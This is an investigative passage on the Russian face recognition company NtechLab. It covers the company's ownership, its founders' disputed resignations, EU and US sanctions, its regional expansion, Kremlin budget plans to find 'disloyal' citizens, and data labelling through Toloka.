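Rostec has described its relationship with NtechLab in different ways. In an undated text about Nazarov's work, it counted NtechLab among its joint ventures with private capital. In August 2023 Rostec's head, Sergey Chemezov, told Putin that "our system" was in use in Russian cities. A year later, Rostec called NtechLab its "technological partner" in *ИИ найдет потерянных кошек и собак в Подмосковье* (2024), a press release about finding lost cats and dogs from photographs. The trade outlet ComNews used the same term in November 2026 in *Искусственный интеллект NtechLab помог найти более 8 тысяч преступников в Новосибирской области* (2026), a report on police cameras in the Novosibirsk region. A technology partner need not own any of the company, so Rostec may have given up its direct stake, but it clearly still has an interest in NtechLab's sales.

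NtechLab's ownership has become harder to check. By April 2025 the holding company had moved its registration from Cyprus to a special administrative district in Kaliningrad, where it is called IPJSC NTK. Its entry in the Russian company register does not disclose its owners or managers.

### Two resignations and a disputed vote

Kabakov left first. He told the news site Eurasianet that he wrote a resignation letter and left the board in December 2021 (Venkina, *Russia*, 2024). Kukharenko, by then head of research, resigned two or three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. One left Russia in December 2021 and the other in March 2022, presumably Kabakov first. Both say they signed an anti-war petition after the invasion.

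The founders gave their reasons publicly in March 2023, two days after Reuters published its investigation of how police used the cameras against protesters. Masri reports in *Founders of AI company NtechLab say they resigned over projects in Russia* that they had wanted the company to end all its work in Russia and move its Russia-based employees abroad, while the management wanted to carry on. The founders said these discussions began after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in August 2020. "It became clear that the country is moving towards a disaster," Kukharenko said, but added that nobody could have imagined a war. He said that most shareholders had sided with the management, leaving the founders no option but to resign.

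NtechLab did not answer Reuters at first, but then gave a different account. According to The Insider's *Founders of facial recognition software developer NtechLab resign*, the company said that the board had decided unanimously to stay in Russia and that nobody, including Kukharenko and Kabakov, had used a veto. The founders replied that the question had never come to a vote.

The two accounts of the vote conflict unless the board voted after the founders had left. That would explain why the vote was unanimous, but it would make the remark that the founders did not use their vetoes misleading. Minutes of the meeting would settle the matter.

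The founders' veto matters less than the company implied. NtechLab was already working in Russia, so vetoing a decision to stay would have left its Russian contracts and staff in place without committing the company to leave. The veto could have mattered more for new contracts or new investors, depending on what it covered.

Kukharenko's claim about the shareholders is easier to believe. Rostec had invested partly to sell the software to Russian public bodies, and RDIF was a state fund, so neither had much reason to support leaving Russia. People familiar with the company's internal discussions have also said that its leaders talked in 2021 about moving abroad and that investors resisted. This supports the founders' account of the disagreement, though it places the talks a little later than they do.

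### The founders' account against the dates

The company completed its deal with a Russian state fund about a month after Navalny's poisoning on 20 August 2020, which may be when the founders began pressing to leave. The deal was probably well advanced before the poisoning, since such deals take time to negotiate. The money was also meant largely for expansion abroad, which would have suited founders who hoped to move the business out of Russia. But the deal gave the Russian state a further interest in the company just when, by the founders' account, they had begun to want to end its Russian work.

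In 2020 Kukharenko also offered public reassurance, telling TechCrunch, "We vet our partners so we can trust them." He added that the company knew its partners would not use the technology for bad purposes. bne IntelliNews repeated these remarks in its report on the deal. By the time he made them, the press had reported that police were using face recognition against activists.

Both founders were still at NtechLab in early 2021, when police used Moscow's cameras against Navalny's supporters a few months after he was poisoned. Kabakov stayed on the board for about 16 months after the poisoning, and Kukharenko remained for about 18 months.

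These dates rule out a prompt break over Navalny, but the founders' disagreement may still have been real at the time. People who want to change a company often stay and argue for a while, because founders who leave lose whatever influence they have. Kabakov's departure before the invasion also supports their account, because he cannot have been reacting to the war or the sanctions that followed.

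Masri reports that the founders declined to explain why they wanted to end the Russian work. They may have been concerned for protesters, or they may simply have wanted to leave Russia to sell in richer markets. Indukaev suggests that NtechLab's work for the state had damaged its reputation in the West. In 2016 Kukharenko had intended to keep the company in Russia for its mathematicians and programmers while opening offices in Silicon Valley and Europe, but those offices never opened.

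Fear is another possibility. In September 2021 the Russian authorities arrested Ilya Sachkov, the head of the cybersecurity firm Group-IB, on suspicion of treason. Indukaev expected the case to make other security companies think about moving abroad. Kabakov resigned about three months after the arrest. The danger of arrest might also explain why the founders kept their disagreement private while they lived in Russia, but not why they waited another year after leaving to describe it.

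A withdrawal by NtechLab would have ended its updates and technical support, but it would not have switched off Moscow's cameras, because the city ran the software itself and had other suppliers.

### The Anti-Corruption Foundation's list

Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation had demanded an explanation from the founders well before they spoke to Reuters. In 2022 it put both men on a list of people it wanted Western governments to sanction. The list has no legal force.

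The Anti-Corruption Foundation removed Kukharenko and Kabakov from its sanctions list that August because they had left Russia and condemned the invasion. They had also given it information. In its *Update to the ACF sanctions lists* (2022), dated 12 August, the foundation thanked people it had taken off the list a week earlier for "active repentance" and said their information had helped it add those responsible for introducing and maintaining Moscow's face recognition. It called the people who developed, installed and maintained the system "among the organizers of political repression". The notice does not name its informants, but the foundation's next decision makes clear that the founders were among them.

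In October, after public criticism, the Anti-Corruption Foundation put both men back and admitted that it had not followed its own criteria. It said that their repentance was "not public enough" and that their information did not compare in importance with "their contribution in building the police state". It asked them to condemn the war unequivocally, repent for having cooperated with Putin's regime, and repair the damage with "real deeds".

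By March 2023 the list included the founders and chief executives of NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian, according to Masri. None of the three companies answered her questions about it. NtechLab's founders told Reuters that month that they had broken with the company and opposed the war, which met part of the foundation's demand. But in the remarks Reuters published, neither man expressed regret for building the software or selling it to Moscow.

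In 2024, Kabakov and Kukharenko told Venkina that they had gradually come to oppose continuing the company's projects in Russia. Kukharenko said the split happened because the founders had "different views on the company's future" from the main shareholders and their management, which could mean a commercial disagreement or a moral one.

Kukharenko also told Carlson and colleagues that he and Kabakov had broken off all connections with NtechLab and no longer held shares. The registry findings are consistent with this, since neither man is among the six shareholders the investigation named, though two others remain unnamed. Kukharenko did not say who had taken over their shares or what the two men had received for them. He said the company had forbidden its employees to communicate with them after their anti-war statement, so they did not know the details of what it was doing. He told Venkina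 that because of the statement "there is no way for us to return to Russia".

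## Sanctions, expansion and the later chief executives

### Who ran NtechLab after the founders

Alexander Minin was NtechLab's chief executive in December 2019, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab to provide facial recognition for smart cities through Rostelecom subsidiary partnership*. Andrei Telenkov, a mathematician, had succeeded him by October 2021, when Telenkov spoke for the company at a G20 event in Sorrento, Italy. Telenkov was still chief executive when Kabakov left the board in December 2021, so neither founder was running the company at that point.

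It is unclear when Telenkov left. Carlson and colleagues cite an October 2023 announcement by the company's chief executive without naming the person, and by March 2024 they were calling Telenkov a former chief executive. Alexei Palamarchuk took over in January 2024. Startup Village's conference biography, *Aleksei Palamarchuk*, lists senior posts in government agencies and at two telecoms companies, Rostelecom and ER-Telecom, which is useful experience for a company that sells to regional governments. Rostec (2026) quoted him as general director on 17 March 2026, but it is unclear whether he still holds the post in December. Vasily Brovko was chairman of the board in April 2026.

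Both men have spoken mostly about what the software can do. In Sorrento, Telenkov said it could search 1.5 billion photographs, about ten for every person in Russia, in less than 0.3 seconds. He talked about preventing crime, helping the elderly and finding missing children. Carlson and colleagues point out that he did not mention the arrests of Navalny's supporters earlier that year.

Later that month he told the state news agency TASS that NtechLab was working with several dozen schools. TASS's *Dozens of Russian schools test cutting-edge facial recognition systems* quotes him as saying that "black lists" would keep out people who were wanted by the authorities "or potentially dangerous". The second category is much vaguer, because somebody has to decide who counts as dangerous, and a person could be listed without having committed any offence. In Biometric Update's *Biometrics adoption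 pushes NtechLab onto Russia’s fastest-growing companies list*, Telenkov said that without intelligent video analytics "a city cannot be smart and safe".

Palamarchuk has talked about new markets. In September 2024 he told Rostec (2024) that the company's algorithms were accurate and fast enough for a car's small on-board computer to recognise drivers. The Moscow Times reported in July 2025 that NtechLab had tested its system at one of Moscow's four airports, and Palamarchuk said it could also monitor crowding in terminals. In March 2026 he said the software helped to "prevent possible critical situations" in the regions.

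None of these remarks deals with privacy, consent or data protection, and it is unclear what either man thinks about regulating face recognition. The earlier leaders were more forthcoming. Kukharenko and Kabakov argued publicly that safety mattered more than privacy, and Ivanov said in 2017 that the technology needed rules. They were answering questions about an app that anyone could use, while their successors mostly sell to officials, who may not ask about these issues.

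### The EU listing of July 2023

The EU put NtechLab on its human rights sanctions list on 20 July 2023, 16 days after the Strasbourg court ruled for Glukhin. It did so through the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023). The EU created the list in 2020 for serious human rights violations anywhere in the world, so the legal ground for listing NtechLab was repression inside Russia, not the war in Ukraine. In July 2023 the list included only 20 companies and other bodies, according to Gessant's *EU sanctions 18 individuals and five entities responsible for human rights violations*.

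The Council argued that NtechLab worked with Moscow's Department of Information Technologies to develop the city's face recognition system. It said that the Moscow police receive data from the system and used it to monitor and arbitrarily detain journalists and opposition activists, and to track down men avoiding the draft. The Council therefore concluded that NtechLab was responsible for "providing technical or material support for serious human rights violations".

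The Council added four other bodies on the same day. It held the Moscow police and the IT department responsible for the violations. It held Tevian, a rival supplier, and Elektronnaya Moskva, a city company that organised the tenders for the software, responsible for supporting them, as it did NtechLab. The three Moscow officials on the list were the police chief Oleg Baranov, the IT minister Eduard Lysenko and the deputy mayor Natalia Sergunina. The other nine people were eight prison officials and an agent of the FSB, Russia's security service, whom the Council linked to the treatment of Navalny and another opposition politician, Vladimir Kara-Murza.

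The Council named no current or former NtechLab executive. Baranov ran the police force that used the system. His entry lists NtechLab as an "associated entity", but the Council did not say he had any role in the firm, so Carlson and colleagues' description of him as affiliated with the company could mislead.

NtechLab's usual defence, that customers run the software themselves, does not answer this charge, because a company can support a violation without operating anything. However, the Council cites no individual cases, and its text on Tevian is the same as its text on NtechLab apart from the names, so its reasons do not show how much either program contributed. The Council also left out VisionLabs, although its software ran on the same city cameras and, according to the transport department, in the metro.

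The listing obliges EU banks and companies to freeze NtechLab's assets and forbids anyone in the EU to give it money or other economic resources. Listed individuals also face a travel ban, but none of NtechLab's managers is on the list. Agence Europe's *EU extends sanctions for serious human rights violations by 1 year* (2025) reports that the Council prolonged the listings until 8 December 2026. The scheme behind them expires on the same day, so both need renewing for the sanctions to continue.

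It is unclear how NtechLab answered the Council's reasons. The listing gave the company a good reason to move its holding company out of Cyprus, an EU country, which it had done by April 2025. NtechLab also stood to lose at least one EU customer, the Latvian water park Līvu Akvaparks, which had used its software to help guests find photographs of themselves. The news site Delfi reported that similar technology was in use there in April 2023. The park did not tell Carlson and colleagues whether this had continued.

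### Export controls and computer chips

The United States acted later and through export controls, when the Commerce Department put NtechLab and Tevian on its Entity List on 11 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) states that the Russian government used the two companies' products "to track and target peaceful protesters and activists". Anyone who wants to send NtechLab goods, software or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. The listing does not freeze the company's money.

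The US Treasury, which handles asset freezes, keeps a separate list. Base's *Ntechlab* (2026), a page from a commercial screening service, showed no match on that list in April 2026. It did show a Canadian listing but filed it under Australia, so the entry needs checking against Canada's own documents. One of these, Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2025), cites Moscow's face recognition among the reasons for new sanctions and adds Sergunina, but not NtechLab. An earlier or later Canadian order may name the company. Base listed no British, Swiss or Ukrainian matches, and TBIJ reported in March 2024 that Switzerland had not sanctioned NtechLab.

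NtechLab lost its official source of the best-known processors for neural networks before the American listing, when Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. But processors already in Russia kept working, and face recognition does not need very many of them. Kukharenko said in 2020 that one graphics processor could handle more than 100 cameras. At that rate, a region with 5,000 cameras would need fewer than 50 processors, and a buyer could get that number through a reseller in another country. It is unclear where NtechLab and its customers have bought their processors since 2022.

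### Expansion in Russia and abroad

NtechLab grew quickly in Russia after the founders left. The table gives the company's and Rostec's own counts.

| Date | Russian regions | Countries | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | More than 30 | NtechLab |
| 2022 | Not given | 36 | A Rostec memo |
| October 2023 | 60 | Not given | NtechLab's chief executive |
| April 2026 | 77 | 37 | Brovko, the board chairman |

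Brovko's figures come from www1.ru's *Russian AI developer NtechLab entered foreign markets and earned billions* (2026). Russia counts 89 regions, including the parts of Ukraine it claims to have annexed, so by this measure NtechLab had covered most of the country. The number of countries it covered hardly changed.

The number of regions doesn't show how large each project is, though. In 2019 the company had 250 video streams in the Siberian city of Tyumen, and Minin called that one of the largest projects in Russia. A contract of that size would add one region to the total, as would a network of several thousand cameras. The company's partners have also exaggerated its reach. Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, told Putin in August 2023 that "every camera" in Russian cities had NtechLab's face recognition. But www1.ru puts NtechLab's market share at 33% in Moscow, which has the country's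 biggest camera network.

NtechLab's revenue grew 30% in 2025, to 2 billion roubles (about $24 million). Government customers in Russia supplied 40% of it, Russian businesses 25% and foreign clients 35%. The company also signed agreements in Algeria, South Africa and Thailand that year. It was therefore still able to sell abroad under sanctions, although it might have sold more without them.

Its best-known foreign job was the 2022 football World Cup in Qatar. The evidence is a Rostec memo stating that "the Rostec system" was in use there. When Carlson and colleagues asked FIFA's head of security, Helmut Spahn, he neither confirmed nor denied this, and said that FIFA was not responsible for technology the host country's authorities might use. Rostec also complained in the memo that the Russian government was doing too little to promote the product in friendly countries.

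In Russia, NtechLab's systems now do more than look for wanted people. According to www1.ru, they also record offences by scooter riders, check that rubbish collectors come on time, and play voice messages to people who break the rules in parks and museums. The company also sells a portable kit with 24 cameras that runs for up to eight hours without mains power. As of March 2024, Carlson and colleagues had found no evidence that Russia was using NtechLab's system in occupied Ukraine, though Donetsk residents told them that many more cameras had appeared in public places.

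### The Kremlin's budget for finding the disloyal

Documents leaked from the presidential administration are the clearest sign of what the Russian state wanted from this expansion. The Estonian outlet Delfi obtained them and shared them with Carlson and colleagues. They come from the department that handles domestic politics under Sergey Kiriyenko, and the latest are from December 2023.

The administration planned to spend at least 11.2 billion roubles (more than €111 million) between 2024 and 2026 on a platform to collect and analyse video. TBIJ reports that the platform would link camera networks across Russia. In one budget line, officials described the purpose as identifying threats "in the field of internal policy", including checking individuals for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior". They also planned to buy a face recognition licence from NtechLab for more than 80 million roubles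 a year.

The sale was worth only about 4% of NtechLab's 2025 revenue. Over three years, the licence would take up about 2% of the budget.

The documents matter more for the purpose they give. In Moscow, NtechLab could point out that police bought face recognition to catch criminals and that several companies supplied it. In these documents, the intended buyer was a political office, the stated aim was to find disloyal people, and the plan named NtechLab's software. The budget is only a plan, and the documents do not establish that the administration bought the licence, that the platform works, or that NtechLab knew the platform's purpose. If the sale went ahead on schedule, it happened after Palamarchuk became chief executive.

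### Novosibirsk and the projects of 2026

Officials have publicly presented the regional systems as a way to catch criminals and find lost children. Their favourite example is the Novosibirsk region in Siberia, which has used NtechLab's software since 2023. Sergei Tsukar, the region's digital development minister, told ComNews in November 2026 that the project had 5,000 cameras and had helped police detain nearly 4,000 offenders in ten months. The system had also helped find more than 260 missing children since April 2025. Relatives give the police a photograph of the child, and the software searches city camera footage for that face.

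Finding lost children is a real benefit, and one that few people would object to. But the published figures disagree with each other:

- In May 2026, www1.ru's *FindFace Multi by NtechLab* (2026) gave the number of cameras as 1,400. The network may have grown since, or the higher figure may include cameras without face recognition.
- ComNews reported that the system had caught more than 8,000 criminals in three years. A week earlier, РБК's *В регионе с помощью «Безопасного города» задержали и нашли 8 тыс. человек* (2026) had described the 8,000 as people who were either missing or suspected of an offence.
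- Tsukar said that detentions tripled in 2025, to almost 3,000. Rostec's *Domestic AI Helped Find more than 5,000 Criminals and Missing People* (2026) put the rise at 60%. The total for 2024 would be about 1,000 by Tsukar's account and about 1,900 by Rostec's.

All these numbers come from officials, Rostec or the company, and their omissions matter more than the discrepancies between them. They do not include how many people police stopped by mistake, the grounds for the detentions, or how many of the detainees courts later convicted. The grounds are the most important of these, given what happened in Moscow. There is also no estimate of how many of the wanted people and children police would have found without the cameras.

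ComNews and Rostec both give the accuracy as more than 99.9%, but neither explains what that figure measures. If it meant that the software wrongly flagged one passer-by in 1,000, and the cameras scanned 100,000 people a day, police would get 100 false alerts a day, compared with about 13 detentions. The true rate of false alerts may be far lower, but nobody has published it.

More regions followed in the autumn. CNews' *Отечественные нейросети NtechLab усилят безопасность на Кубани* (2026) reported in September that police in the Krasnodar region, in southern Russia, had begun using the software to identify criminals. Rostec had already counted Krasnodar among the system's users in March, so this may have extended an earlier project. NtechLab also had a project that month for streets and parks in Tuva, a republic in southern Siberia, according to CNews' *Нейросеть NtechLab сделает улицы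 и парки Республики Тыва безопаснее* (2026). The Tomsk region planned to start in November with a system that, according to ComNews, could find lost children and elderly people as well as criminals.

### Sorting faces by ethnicity

Some face recognition software can also guess a person's ethnicity, using a neural network trained on photographs labelled by ethnic group. Police could use such software to pick people out of a crowd by how they look, rather than to search for particular individuals named on a watchlist.

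*Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm*, an investigation by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, found that NtechLab's FindFace code included "race". This is evidence that the company had at least provided for the feature in its software, but it does not establish how well the feature worked or whether any customer used it. The evidence on two competitors, Tevian and VisionLabs, is firmer. AxxonSoft, a Russian maker of video software, told IPVM in 2021 that it had used face recognition from both companies that included ethnicity attributes, and that it had since switched this off.

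### The people who labelled the data

NtechLab and Tevian got some of the labelled pictures they needed to train their networks through the gig work platform Toloka, according to TBIJ's investigation of the platform. Some tasks asked workers to photograph their own faces. One, which TBIJ does not attribute to either company in particular, offered $0.50 for five photographs from people of African, Latino or Asian heritage. Face recognition tends to make more mistakes with non-white faces, and more varied photographs can reduce those mistakes, so this task is not evidence of ethnicity detection. In other tasks, workers drew boxes around human bodies or watched short clips and noted what the person was doing.

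The workers lived in countries including India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They could often see which company had set a task, but learned little about what the task was for. "Nobody knows how they are training the data," said one Indian worker, whom TBIJ calls Santosh. He was worried to learn that his work for NtechLab might have helped the police track people for political reasons.

There is also a dispute about sanctions. Toloka belonged to the Dutch arm of Yandex, the Russian technology group, and EU companies may not provide services to NtechLab. TBIJ found two screen recordings of the same task that users had uploaded in September 2023, two months after the EU sanctioned NtechLab. One showed news headlines from 4 September, so the task was probably still open then.

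Toloka replied that NtechLab's contract was with Toloka's Russian subsidiary, that the volume of work was "immaterial", and that none of Toloka's EU, Swiss or American companies had ever served NtechLab or been paid by it. If so, the Dutch group may have stayed within the rules, but TBIJ also found that the companies listed as running the platform were Dutch and Swiss. Payment records could show whether Toloka's account is right. Yandex's Russian arm, which had begun moving Russian clients to a separate platform in December 2023, confirmed in March 2024 that it was still working with NtechLab.
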